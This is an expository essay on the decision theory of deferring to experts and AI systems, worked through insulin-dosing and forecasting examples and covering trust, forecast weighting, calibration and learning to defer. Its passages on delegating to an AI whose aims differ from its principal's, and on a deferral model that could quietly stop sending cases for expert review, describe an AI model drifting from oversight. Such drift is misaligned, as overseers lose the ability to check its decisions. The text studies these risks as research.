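Dorst and colleagues' main result is that three conditions are equivalent: a person totally trusts an expert; for every possible decision, she expects to do at least as well by letting the expert choose as by choosing for herself; and she expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as her own on every strictly proper score. A score is strictly proper if a person expects to do best on it only by reporting what she believes.

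To see why delegation requires Total Trust, suppose that if the doctor learned the program expected at least 18 hours in range from a treatment, she would expect only 16. The alternative is a treatment certain to give just under 18 hours. The program picks the uncertain treatment whenever its estimate is 18 or more, but in those cases the doctor expects only 16 hours from it, so she would do better to choose the certain one herself.

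The other direction is easy to see when the choice is between two doses. The program picks the first if it expects the first to do at least as well as the second, that is, if its estimate of the difference is at least zero. A doctor who totally trusts the program expects the same when she learns this. She therefore agrees with whichever dose it picks and can't expect to gain by choosing for herself. Decisions with more options need a longer proof.

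Choosing which estimate to report is itself a decision, with the accuracy score as its reward. Anyone willing to let an expert make every decision must therefore expect the expert's estimates to score at least as well as their own. But expecting the expert to do better on a single accuracy score is not enough to justify delegating every decision. In one of Dorst and colleagues' examples, a person expects the expert to have a better Brier score than hers on every claim. Yet if she learned that the expert was 90% sure of a particular claim, she would be only 80% sure of it herself. If a bet won $15 when the claim was true and lost $85 when it was false, the expert would accept it, expecting to gain $5, while she would expect to lose $5. A hospital that finds that its program has a better Brier score than its doctors has therefore not shown that the program should make every decision.

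Some philosophers hold that the Brier score is the only reasonable measure of accuracy, and on their view the equivalence fails. Dorst and colleagues take this failure as a reason to accept many measures. A proof in Molinari's *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) makes their position more attractive. His measures of inaccuracy add up what a person would lose by accepting bad bets and declining good ones, and they differ in how much weight they give to each bet. Requiring the expert to do better on all of these measures amounts to requiring the expert to do better whatever bets the person faces. A doctor who doesn't know which decisions she will face has a practical reason to want an expert who meets this requirement.

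Both proofs assume finitely many possible states. Doses in whole units up to some maximum satisfy this assumption, but a glucose level that can take any value in a range satisfies it only after rounding.

Total Trust is also a strict condition. Dorst and colleagues prove that it requires one's own probabilities to be an average of those the expert might have. In the example of the better program, the doctor's probability for 40 must therefore lie between 0.2 and 0.9. If it is 0.95, she would want to accept a bet on 40 that is worth taking only at a probability of 0.92 or more, but the program would always decline it. She therefore can't let the program make every decision. She should still let it set the dose, because giving 40 herself has an expected loss of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 and the program's choice has none.

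### An expert on one subject

Most expertise is limited in this way. People defer to a weather forecaster about rain but not about what to do with old bananas. Dorst and colleagues call this local deference and define it by restricting Total Trust to quantities that depend only on the answer to one question, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. They proved that local trust in an estimate still goes with expecting it to be more accurate. The argument about the two doses also still applies to a choice between two options. For more than two options, they conjectured, but did not prove, that a person who locally trusts an expert should let her make every decision that depends on that question.

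*Local Trust*, a post explaining these ideas, gives an example in which local trust and Reflection differ even though the expert may be completely sure of herself. A farmer thinks rain tomorrow is 40% likely. He knows the following about a forecaster.

| Forecast | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 of days | always |
| 75% | 1/3 of days | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 of days | 25% |
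| 0% | 1/5 of days | never |

If he learns only that her forecast is at least 75%, his probability of rain becomes (1/15 + 0.7 × 1/3) ÷ (1/15 + 1/3) = 0.75, which just meets the threshold. His probability also meets the other thresholds, so he totally trusts her about rain. But if he learns that her forecast is exactly 75%, he should move to 70%, because she is slightly overconfident on those days.

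Suppose a farmer gains $28 by sowing today if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't, so sowing is worthwhile only if rain is at least 72% likely. He thinks rain is 40% likely, so on his own he would not sow and would gain nothing. If he lets the forecaster decide, she sows whenever her forecast is 75% or 100%. That happens on 40% of days, and it rains on three-quarters of them, so he gains 0.3 × $28 − 0.1 × $72 = $1.20 on average. If he hears the forecast and then decides for himself, he sows only when it is 100%, which happens on one day in 15, and gains $28 ÷ 15 = $1.87 on average.

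So he should prefer the forecaster's decision to one based on his prior opinion, but he does even better by combining her forecast with what he knows about her. This helps only when the probability of rain needed to justify sowing is between 70% and 75%. If the decision needs only 50%, they would make the same choice, so listening to her forecast and deciding himself would only take up his time. The gain also depends on his being right that she is overconfident. If it rained on 75% of the days when she forecast 75%, his correction would lose him money.

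Total Trust in every decision would rule out even this small disagreement. If a bet on rain counted only on days when she forecast 75%, and was worth taking only if rain was at least 72% likely, she would accept it and the farmer would expect to lose. His trust is local because it covers bets on rain alone, but not bets that depend on both rain and her forecast.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

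Philosophers disagree about whether someone in the farmer's position should use his own reasons at all. Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski are the best-known sources of preemptionism, the view that an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons. On the opposing view, total evidence, the authority's judgement is one more reason, perhaps a very weighty one. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies the dispute to AI systems and sides with total evidence.

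The main argument for replacement is the authority's track record. If the authority is right more often than you are, overriding its verdict for your own reasons will tend to make you wrong more often. Suppose the question is whether the patient needs more than 45 units. The program is right 90% of the time and the doctor 70%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the program is right with probability (0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or about 79%. If accuracy is all that matters, the doctor should always side with the program, because any compromise that sometimes favored her own answer would make her less accurate.

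This settles which answer she should pick, but not how confident she should be. If she has replaced her reasons with the program's verdict, she is 90% confident whether or not she would have agreed with it. If she keeps her reasons, she is 79% confident when she and the program disagree and about 95% when they agree. At 79%, she might reasonably order another blood test before giving a large dose, but preemptionism discards the information she would need to make that decision.

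However, the calculation holds only if the two sets of errors are independent. The doctor and the program read the same records, so her opinion may add little new information. If it adds none, 90% is the right figure in both cases, and including her reasons would count the same evidence twice. Preemptionism is the right rule for that doctor, but not for one who knows something missing from the records, such as that the patient has stopped eating.

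Lange argues that three standard objections to preemptionism become more serious when the authority is an AI system. First, authorities can miss things that a non-expert knows, and an AI system's good record may lead people to assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Second, people can be stuck with a bad authority, and an AI system does not show the hesitation or incoherence that might expose a bad human one. Third, someone who gives up her own reasons may get only an output in return, because many systems do not supply reasons that she could examine.

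Lange's objection about hesitation is too general, because a program that states its confidence shows a kind of hesitation. The objection applies to Kaddour and colleagues' coding agents, whose confidence was barely lower when they were wrong, but much less to Li, Yu and colleagues' web-searching agents.

Lange recommends deferring by default, but withholding or revisiting deference in four circumstances: the question falls outside the area in which the system has been validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. This rule is closer to preemptionism than his argument suggests. When none of the four applies, the doctor gives 40 units, as she would under preemptionism, but she has to keep thinking about the case to notice when one does.

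He counts this as an advantage because a doctor who keeps thinking also keeps her skills. That is a good reason for a hospital to have its doctors work out doses themselves from time to time, but it doesn't justify giving the program less weight with this patient.

### An adviser with different aims

So far the expert has wanted what the person deferring wants. Suppose now that the program aims at tighter glucose control than the doctor does and therefore sets doses too high by her standards. Let b be the average difference, in units, between the dose it gives and the dose she would want with full information. Let v be the variance of its errors around that average. If her loss is the square of the distance between the dose given and the dose she would want, then the program's error is b + e, where e averages zero, and her expected loss from letting it decide is

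E[(b + e)²] = b² + 2b × E[e] + E[e²] = b² + v

If she decides without the program and her errors average zero, her expected loss is her error variance. She should let the program decide if b² + v is smaller than that variance. In the earlier example, the program's variance was 25 and the doctor's was 100, so the program should decide as long as b² is below 75, which means a bias of less than about 8.7 units in either direction. With a bias of eight units, the program's expected loss is 64 + 25 = 89, and with nine it is 81 + 25 = 106.

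Eight units is a large bias, but if the doctor knows about it, she can subtract eight from the program's dose instead of accepting the dose as given. This lowers her expected loss to 25, and she could lower it further by averaging the corrected dose with her own. If the program's bias is equally likely to be eight units too high or eight too low, the average bias is zero and she has nothing to subtract. Her expected loss from delegating is still 89, because b² is 64 either way.

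Subtracting a known bias works with a program that reports the same dose whatever the doctor does with it, but it may not work with a person, who can change the report in response. Suppose the doctor knows only that the patient needs between 30 and 70 units, with every dose in that range equally likely. A specialist knows the exact dose but wants to give four units more. If the doctor subtracts four from whatever the specialist tells her, the specialist has a reason to add eight. As each adjusts to the other, the doctor soon can't infer the exact dose from the number the specialist reports.

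A less precise report can still be credible. Suppose the specialist says only "low" or "high", and the doctor gives 36 units for "low" and 56 for "high". A specialist who knows that the patient needs 42 units wants to give 46, which is halfway between the two doses, so she has no preference between the reports. If the patient needs less than 42, she prefers to say "low", and if the patient needs more, she prefers "high". The doctor's doses also make sense, because "low" then means a need between 30 and 42, with a midpoint of 36, and "high" means a need between 42 and 70, with a midpoint of 56. With three or more categories, a specialist with this bias would exaggerate.

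| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The doctor decides without advice and gives 50 | 133 |
| The specialist reports "low" or "high" and the doctor decides | 49 |
| The specialist decides | 16 |

If the specialist decides, every decision is off by her four-unit bias, but it uses everything she knows. With a bias of ten units or more, even the two-word report is useless, because she would always say "high". Letting her decide is still better for the doctor than deciding without advice until the bias reaches about 11.5 units.

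Economists have long studied the choice between delegating a decision and asking for a report. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, credit Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) with showing how the best arrangement depends on how closely the two parties' aims agree. They object that such models assume the principal, the person who might delegate, knows the other party's bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems.

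### Delegating everything or one task

Herrmann and colleagues ask when a principal who is unsure of both an agent's beliefs and its aims should hand over every decision. They conclude that the two must agree almost perfectly. If learning exactly what the agent believes and wants would lead the principal to prefer one action to another, the agent must prefer that action too. This must hold for every pair of actions and every set of beliefs and aims that she thinks the agent might have.

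The proof starts from a single disagreement. Suppose one possible version of the agent would choose action A where the principal, knowing what that version believes and wants, would choose B. Then there are two plans that differ only if the agent is that version, in which case one leads to A and the other to B. The agent picks the plan that leads to A, but the principal expects the other plan to turn out better. One disagreement is therefore enough to make delegating everything a mistake.

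This requires a very rich set of decisions, in which any two actions can be spliced together in this way. Herrmann and colleagues also assume that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and aims and that both parties maximise expected utility, though they grant that real AI systems may not. They argue that less orderly agents would only make the problem harder. That is plausible, but the result has little bearing on any particular job, because a system built for one job, such as a hospital's dosing program, is not asked to decide everything.

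The requirement is much looser for a single kind of decision. Suppose the program's developer gave a dangerous overnight low a loss of 5, whereas the doctor gives it 10. The program then gives 50 units whenever its probability that 40 is the right dose is below about 0.44, while the doctor would want 50 only below about 0.29. They disagree only about patients whose probability falls between 0.29 and 0.44. For a patient at 0.35, the program's choice of 50 has an expected loss of 3.5 by the doctor's standards, against 2.6 for 40. If one patient in ten is like this, the disagreement adds an average of 0.09 to the expected loss per patient. The program should still set the doses if its better information reduces the average loss by more than that.

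Herrmann and colleagues state the general rule the same way, that a principal should delegate if the agent's expected loss, by the principal's standards and over the decisions likely to come up, is no greater than the principal's own. They also consider the agent's reach (the options available to it), which the dosing calculation leaves out. A program connected to an insulin pump can change the rate every few minutes through the night, which a doctor on morning rounds can't do, so delegating to the program may be worthwhile even if it is no better than the doctor at judging a dose.

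In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, chance assigns the principal one of three boxes, which she can open or leave shut. Opening the first is worth 2 on average and opening the second is worth 0. The third would lose money, so she leaves it shut. An agent with the same beliefs, aims and decision rule may be assigned any of these boxes or one of two others, worth 2.5 and 5. The principal averages about 0.67 per box and the agent 1.9, so she would gain by delegating even if the agent kept any fee below 1.23, although a fee is a conflict of interest. Herrmann and colleagues use a more complicated score that also counts missed winnings as losses, but it gives the same ranking.

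Reach can also be a reason not to delegate. A pump that can correct a dose at three in the morning could also deliver a dangerous one while nobody is watching. In the boxes example, the result would have reversed if the agent had mistakenly thought two extra boxes were worth opening.

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much people should delegate to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover"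 of society. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that Sam Altman of OpenAI had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said Axios had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. His distinction is sound, and close to the one Herrmann and colleagues draw between delegating one kind of decision and delegating all of them. Supporters of a handover favour the example of self-driving cars, but a good safety record on the road supports letting AI drive and is very little evidence for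 letting it govern.

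## How much weight a recommendation should get in an estimate

A doctor who keeps the right to decide still has to choose a number. She can average the program's 40 units and her own 50, giving more weight to the better estimate. The right weight depends on how large each estimate's errors tend to be and how often the two err together.

### The weight with the smallest expected error

Let w be the weight on the program's dose and 1 − w the weight on the doctor's. Her errors have a standard deviation of s and the program's have one of r, and both average zero. The correlation between them, ρ, is 0 if the errors are unrelated, positive if they tend to go in the same direction and negative if they tend to go in opposite directions. The combined dose is off by (1 − w) times her error plus w times the program's, so its expected squared error is

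(1 − w)²s² + w²r² + 2w(1 − w)ρsr

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = (s² − ρsr)/(s² + r² − 2ρsr)

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of five decades of research, traces this method of combining estimates to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. The method assumes that an overdose and an underdose of the same size are equally bad. An insulin overdose is worse, so the doctor may want to give a little less than her best estimate, but she still needs the estimate first.

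In the running example, s is 10 and r is 5. If the errors are independent, w = 100/125 = 0.8, and the combined dose is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 40 = 42 units. Each estimate is weighted in proportion to its precision. The expected squared error is 20, compared with 25 for the program alone and 100 for the doctor alone, so the doctor's estimate is worth including even though it is only a quarter as precise as the program's.

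### Errors in common

Since the doctor and the program read the same records, their errors are probably correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, w = (100 − 25)/(125 − 50) = 1. She should then use 40 as her estimate, because her original estimate adds nothing to the program's.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a model in which each party averages equally informative clues from a common pool. A program four times as precise as the doctor therefore has four times as many clues. If those include all of hers, the correlation is exactly 0.5, and her estimate only repeats part of the program's evidence.

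At higher correlations the program's weight passes 1. With ρ = 0.8 it is 60/45, or 1.33, which gives 36.7 units, less than either party proposed. When both usually err in the same direction and the doctor errs further, a doctor's dose above the program's suggests that both are too high. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the general condition: the less accurate forecaster's weight turns negative once the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. Most doctors would balk at 36.7 units, with good reason. If the errors were in fact independent, a weight of 1.33 would give an expected squared error of 56, compared with 20 for the best weight.

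The more common mistake is to treat shared evidence as independent. Here it matters little, since using a weight of 0.8 when the correlation is 0.5 raises the expected squared error from 25 to 28. It matters more when the program is less accurate than the doctor. Suppose the program's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the doctor already has every clue it uses. She should ignore its recommendation. If she thinks its evidence is independent, she gives the recommendation a weight of 0.2, and her expected squared error rises from 100 to 112.

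Amin and colleagues show that for a person who makes this mistake, any AI helps if she already has less than half of its clues. If she has more than half, only a sufficiently precise AI helps. They also conclude that as AI improves, such a person eventually does worse with its help than the AI does alone, and they call automation inevitable under these assumptions. That is too strong as a forecast, because it depends on people never learning how much of the AI's evidence they already had. A doctor who correctly weights her own estimate and the AI's can expect to do at least as well as the AI alone.

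### When the stated precision is wrong

These calculations need the true size of the program's errors, which is often larger than its stated confidence implies. Suppose the program reports a standard deviation of 5 units, but the true figure is 15 and the errors are independent. The best weight for its recommendation is then 100/325, or about 0.31.

| Weight on the program | Dose | Expected squared error if r = 5 | Expected squared error if r = 15 |
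|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.31 | 46.9 | 50 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 31 | 81 |
| 0.8 | 42 | 20 | 148 |
| 1 | 40 | 25 | 225 |

A doctor who believes the program and gives its recommendation a weight of 0.8 has an expected squared error of 148. That error would be 100 if the doctor ignored the program, and 69 with the right weight.

The cost of a wrong weight follows a simple rule. The expected squared error exceeds its minimum by

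(weight used − best weight)² × (s² + r² − 2ρsr)

The second factor is the average squared gap between the two estimates, so a wrong weight does the most harm when the estimates are often far apart. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) derives the same quadratic form for averages of human and AI predictions. The doctor therefore gains from the program whenever her weight on it is above zero and below twice the best weight. With a best weight of 0.31, the limit is about 0.62, so a weight of 0.5 improves her estimates on average, while 0.8 makes them worse.

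If the doctor can't tell whether r is 5 or 15 and thinks the two equally likely, she should average the variances, 25 and 225, and use 125. Her weight on the recommendation is then 100/225, or 0.44, and her expected squared error is 56. If she trusted the program's claim that r is 5, her expected squared error would be 84. Averaging the standard deviations instead of the variances would understate the program's error, because large errors count for more once squared.

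An equal split is never the best choice in the table, but in both columns it beats ignoring the program. Simple averages have also done well in forecasting for decades. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes the "forecast combination puzzle" of Stock and Watson, who repeatedly found that simple combinations outperformed sophisticated ones. Clemen and Winkler (1986) point out that a simple average requires no information about precision or dependence, whereas optimal weights require both, which a forecaster has to estimate from past errors. Mistakes in those estimates can easily lose more accuracy than the better weights add. Weights are hard to estimate in dosing because nobody observes the dose a patient needed. An equal split is therefore a sensible start with a new program, and the hospital should abandon it only when it has good evidence of which party errs more.

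Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be sure of gaining from an AI system without knowing how accurate it is. Their answer depends on how the person's errors correlate with the system's. Suppose the doctor knows only that r is at most 30. If the errors are independent, the best weight is at least 100/1,000 = 0.1, so any weight between 0 and 0.2 is certain to lower her expected squared error. If the correlation is above one third, no weight is certain to help, because the best weight is negative when r is 30 and positive when r is small.

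One study compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, models that OpenAI has since replaced. The correlation between the people's errors and the models' errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. The first figure is probably less of a problem than it looks, because two forecasters who both say 70% on a yes-or-no question will both miss by 30 points or both miss by 70, in the same direction, even if they worked independently. Prompting the models to reason against the obvious answer lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, but the combined forecasts hardly improved.

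### Allowing for a known bias

If the doctor knows the program's doses are b units too high on average, she can subtract b from them before combining them with her own, and the weights stay the same. With a bias of eight units, the program's 40 becomes 32, and the combined dose is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 32 = 35.6. The expected squared error is 20 again. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes the equivalent for past data, a regression with a constant term. The constant accounts for the bias, and including it gives a smaller squared error than leaving it out.

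If she knows the size of the bias but not its direction, it acts as extra error:

w = (s² − ρsr)/(s² + r² + b² − 2ρsr)

With b = 8 and independent errors, w = 100/189 = 0.53, which gives an estimate of 44.7 units. The expected squared error is 47, less than half that of her own estimate. So even a program with a large bias of unknown direction should get about half the weight.

### Combining answers to yes-or-no questions

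Averaging is often the wrong way to combine probabilities. Suppose two advisers each say there is a 70% chance that the patient needs more than 45 units. Any average of their answers is 70%. But if each has separate evidence, the doctor should be more confident than 70%, because two pieces of evidence for the same answer are stronger than one.

The correct calculation uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 70% is odds of 7/3. If the advisers' evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed, then

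combined odds = first adviser's odds × second adviser's odds ÷ starting odds

The starting odds are the odds before considering either adviser's evidence. If half of similar patients need more than 45 units, the starting odds are 1. Each adviser's 70% corresponds to odds of 7/3, so the combined odds are 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, a probability of 84%. If both advisers based their 70% on only the same blood test, the second adds no information, and the probability stays at 70%.

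The starting odds can change whether a recommendation raises or lowers the estimate. If 90% of similar patients need more than 45 units, an adviser who knows this and puts the chance at 70% for this patient has found evidence against the patient needing that much. If two such advisers each reach 70% from independent evidence, the combined probability falls to 38%.

For rare conditions, whether two recommendations rest on separate or shared evidence can greatly change the estimate. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one patient in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the second flag comes from the same features of the same X-ray, the probability is still 6.5%, and a doctor who took it as confirmation might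 treat a patient who very probably doesn't have the disease.

### What calibration alone cannot guarantee

Multiplying odds requires independent evidence, and correcting for shared evidence requires knowing how much is shared. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied what a rule for combining probabilities can guarantee without independence or that knowledge, when all that is known is that each party is calibrated. The rule turns the parties' probabilities into a yes or a no, always giving the same answer to the same probabilities, and its accuracy is the share of its answers that are right. They proved that such a rule is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the least accurate party only if it essentially always follows the same party.

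A small example, constructed like the cases in their proof, shows what goes wrong. The question is again whether a patient needs more than 45 units.

| Patients | How many need more than 45 | Doctor's probability | Program's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | all | 60% | 30% |
| 10 | none | 60% | 0% |
| 35 | none | 0% | 30% |

The doctor and the program are both calibrated. Of the 25 patients to whom the doctor gives 60%, 15 need more than 45 units, and so do 15 of the 50 to whom the program gives 30%. The average of the two probabilities is below 50% for every patient, so using it means predicting that nobody needs more than 45 units, which is wrong for 15 patients. Using the program's probability alone also produces 15 errors, but using the doctor's alone produces only 10.

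If we add 60 more patients with the doctor's and the program's probabilities swapped, the average is wrong about 30 of the 120 patients, as is following whichever party is more confident. Each party alone is wrong about 25. The general proof works the same way for any rule that sometimes overrules the doctor and sometimes the program. For each party, there is a group of patients in which the rule does worse than that party and no better than the other, so combining the groups makes the rule worse than both.

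The theorem allows one exception, for a party that is completely certain. A calibrated party is always right when it gives a probability of 0% or 100%, so the other can safely defer to it. A probability of 95% is not enough, because it is an average over many patients, and the party may be right far less often when the other disagrees. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party decide and the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes.

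Keeping records of both parties' probabilities and the outcome for each patient restores the gain. In the example, every patient to whom one party gives 60% and the other 30% needs more than 45 units, so a hospital with these records could get all 120 patients right. Independent evidence would also restore the gain, but nobody can assume that a doctor and a program are independent when both read the same chart, so records are the more realistic remedy.

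The result also depends on counting answers as right or wrong. On the same 120 patients, the averaged probability has a Brier score of 0.10, against 0.14 for each party alone (lower is better), even though it gives more wrong answers. Peng and colleagues note that under squared error, a plain average of the probabilities never does worse than the worse party. The same is true of averaging doses, so the theorem is not a reason to avoid averaging 40 and 50. It is a reason for caution about decisions with two options, such as whether to give insulin at all, but it describes a worst case and does not show how often such patients occur.

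### A person's answer and a model's probability

In practice, a person often gives only an answer, while a model gives a probability. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies how calibration changes when software combines the two. Suppose the model sorts patients by kidney function, the doctor sorts them by how much they are eating, and each has the right probability for every group. The best possible combination stays calibrated within the model's groups but generally not within the doctor's. The software receives only her answer, so if she says "more than 45" both when she is 55% sure and when she is 95% sure, it can't tell those patients apart. In a simulation, the calibration error was zero for the model's groups and between 0.09 and 0.14 for the person's.

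Asking the doctor for a probability would preserve more of what she knows, if her probabilities are reliable. Nalisnick and colleagues assume that an expert gives only an answer, because people tend to be bad at stating how confident they are.

They also tested a method that multiplies the model's probability for each possible answer by how often people respond as this person did when that answer is correct. This is another form of the odds rule, and it counts evidence twice if the person and the model share it. With real people's labels for photographs, the best-calibrated version of an image classifier never produced the best combined prediction. On images of skin lesions, the result depended on what the person could see. The best-calibrated classifier gave the best combination on every measure when a simulated person knew only the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location. When the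 simulated person saw the same image as the classifier, the combination was most accurate with the worst-calibrated version. The simulated people were statistical models, so the size of the effect may differ for doctors, but its direction matches the theory. A hospital that improves its classifier's calibration should therefore check the combined estimate again, since it may have become worse.

Assigning each patient to either the doctor or the program avoids counting evidence twice, but it requires knowing which patients the doctor judges better than the program does. If her advantage comes from something she noticed at the bedside, software that reads only the chart can't identify those patients. Nalisnick and colleagues favour combining the two answers in that case.

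## When to follow, override or ask for help

Averaging doesn't help when a decision has only two options, such as sending a patient home or keeping him in hospital. The doctor has to judge whether she is sure enough to follow or override the recommendation, or should ask someone else first.

### How sure is sure enough

Suppose one option is risky and the other cautious. Let p be the probability that the risky option would turn out badly. Needless caution costs c_I, and a risk that turns out badly costs c_II. The expected loss is (1 − p) × c_I for the cautious option and p × c_II for the risky one. The risk is therefore worth taking only if p is at most

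p* = c_I/(c_I + c_II)

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) credits this threshold to Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper on clinical decisions.

The confidence required to follow a recommendation depends on which option is recommended. If the patient needs either 40 or 50 units, 50 is the risky dose. With the earlier losses of 4 for giving too little and 10 for giving too much, the threshold p* is again 4/14, or about 0.29. The doctor should follow a recommendation of 40 if her probability that he needs 40 is above 0.29, but a recommendation of 50 only if her probability that he needs 50 is at least 0.71.

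Whether to follow a recommendation also depends on the patient. Suppose the program recommends 50 units for each of two patients, with a well-calibrated confidence of 70%, so the probability that 50 is too much is 0.3. One patient wears a glucose sensor with an alarm, and a nurse can treat low blood sugar within minutes, so an overdose has a loss of 2. The threshold is 4/6, or 0.67, and the doctor should give 50, which has an expected loss of 0.6 compared with 2.8 for 40. The other patient is going home to an empty flat, and an overdose has a loss of 36. The threshold is 4/40, or 0.1, and the doctor should give 40, because 50 has an expected loss of 10.8. A hospital that set one confidence level for following recommendations of 50 would make the wrong decision for one of these patients, whatever level it chose.

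The doctor only needs to judge how bad one outcome is relative to the other, for example that an overnight low is two and a half times as bad as a day of high glucose. A penalty for overriding the program would change that ratio without changing what the patient needs. The probability has to be accurate only near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.29, mistaking 0.05 for 0.2 does not change the dose, but mistaking 0.35 for 0.25 leads to the wrong one.

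### Abstaining and passing a case on

A program can also decline to recommend anything. The usual rule for this goes back to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970, according to Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for abstaining, the program should abstain when its probability of being wrong is greater than c. If c is 0.2, it should abstain whenever its confidence is below 80%.

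Chow's rule is right when abstaining always carries the same penalty, for example when a laboratory test can settle the question at a fixed price. It is less suitable when the case goes to a person, who may also be wrong. Methods called learning to defer were developed for this situation. Soen and colleagues explain that the program should hand over a case if its own expected loss exceeds the other party's by at least the penalty for asking, and they call this Chow's rule too. If asking carries no penalty and all mistakes are equally bad, this becomes the rule in Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, where the program keeps the case if its best answer is at least as likely to be right as the best available expert.

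The table applies both rules to four kinds of patient, with c at 0.2 for Chow's rule and free advice for learning to defer.

| Patient | Program right | Doctor right | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical patient | 95% | 90% | Keep | Keep |
| Patient the doctor has treated for years | 85% | 97% | Keep | Pass on |
| Patient with contradictory records | 60% | 55% | Pass on | Keep |
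| Patient with a rare condition the doctor specialises in | 60% | 85% | Pass on | Pass on |

The two rules give different results for the doctor's long-standing patient and the patient with contradictory records. The program's confidence is fairly high for the long-standing patient, but the doctor is more likely to be right. Its confidence is low for the patient with contradictory records, but the doctor is also unsure. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, both rules send the doctor half the cases. The final answer is right 84% of the time under learning to defer and 80% under Chow's rule. Chow's rule therefore does slightly worse than letting the doctor decide every case (82%).

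When some mistakes are worse than others, the less accurate party may be the better choice. Suppose the program is right 85% of the time and all its mistakes are overdoses, while the doctor is right 75% of the time and all her mistakes are underdoses. If the loss is 10 for an overdose and 4 for an underdose, the program's expected loss is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 and the doctor's is 0.25 × 4 = 1. The program should pass the case to the doctor if asking her adds less than 0.5 to the expected loss.

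Learning to defer requires an estimate of how often each expert is right on cases like the current one, and training can distort that estimate. Montreuil and colleagues show that many methods train a single set of scores, which add up to 1, for the possible answers and the experts together. Suppose the program's best answer has a 60% chance of being right and one expert has an 80% chance. Under the standard method, even ideal training gives them scores of 0.33 and 0.44. Adding another expert who is also right 80% of the time lowers those scores to 0.23 and 0.31. The expert still scores higher than the program, but the scores don't give the probability that either is right, which is needed to decide whether asking the expert is worthwhile. Montreuil and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating each expert's accuracy separately.

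Asking for help also takes up expert time that other patients need. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that refers cases to experts who are always right but have a queue. The model should refer a case if its accuracy at that confidence level is below 1 − M/e, where e is the loss from an error and M is the total loss from one more review, including the delay to later cases. If an error counts as a loss of 10 and a review as a loss of 1, the threshold is 90%. If the queue is long enough that another review also causes a loss of 2 through delays, M rises to 3 and the threshold falls to 70%.

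In Saketos and colleagues' setting, nobody finds out whether the model was right unless an expert reviews the case. If the model happens to do well on its first few cases at some confidence level, it may stop sending such cases to experts, and nobody would notice if it later made many mistakes on them. Their method therefore assumes the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the reviews so far, which sends more cases to experts early on. A hospital could get similar protection by having doctors review a random sample of the cases the model handles alone.

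### What a second opinion is worth

An expert who knows something the program doesn't may still not be worth asking. Shah and colleagues consider how a hospital should decide which cases people review, and argue that a second opinion matters only if it could change the decision. They define boundary regret as the extra expected loss from keeping the program's choice after hearing the second opinion, instead of making the best choice at that point. The value of asking equals the average boundary regret over everything the expert might say. They give a computer-checked proof of this, though it is a form of a much older result about the value of information. Their contribution is to turn that result into a score for each case and each expert.

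Suppose the program gives a probability of 0.5 that the patient needs 40 units rather than 50. If the loss is 10 for giving too much and 4 for giving too little, 40 is the better dose whenever that probability is above 0.29, so the program recommends 40. If the doctor's opinion would move the probability to either 0.35 or 0.65, the best dose is still 40. Asking her would make the probability more accurate, but it wouldn't improve the choice of dose.

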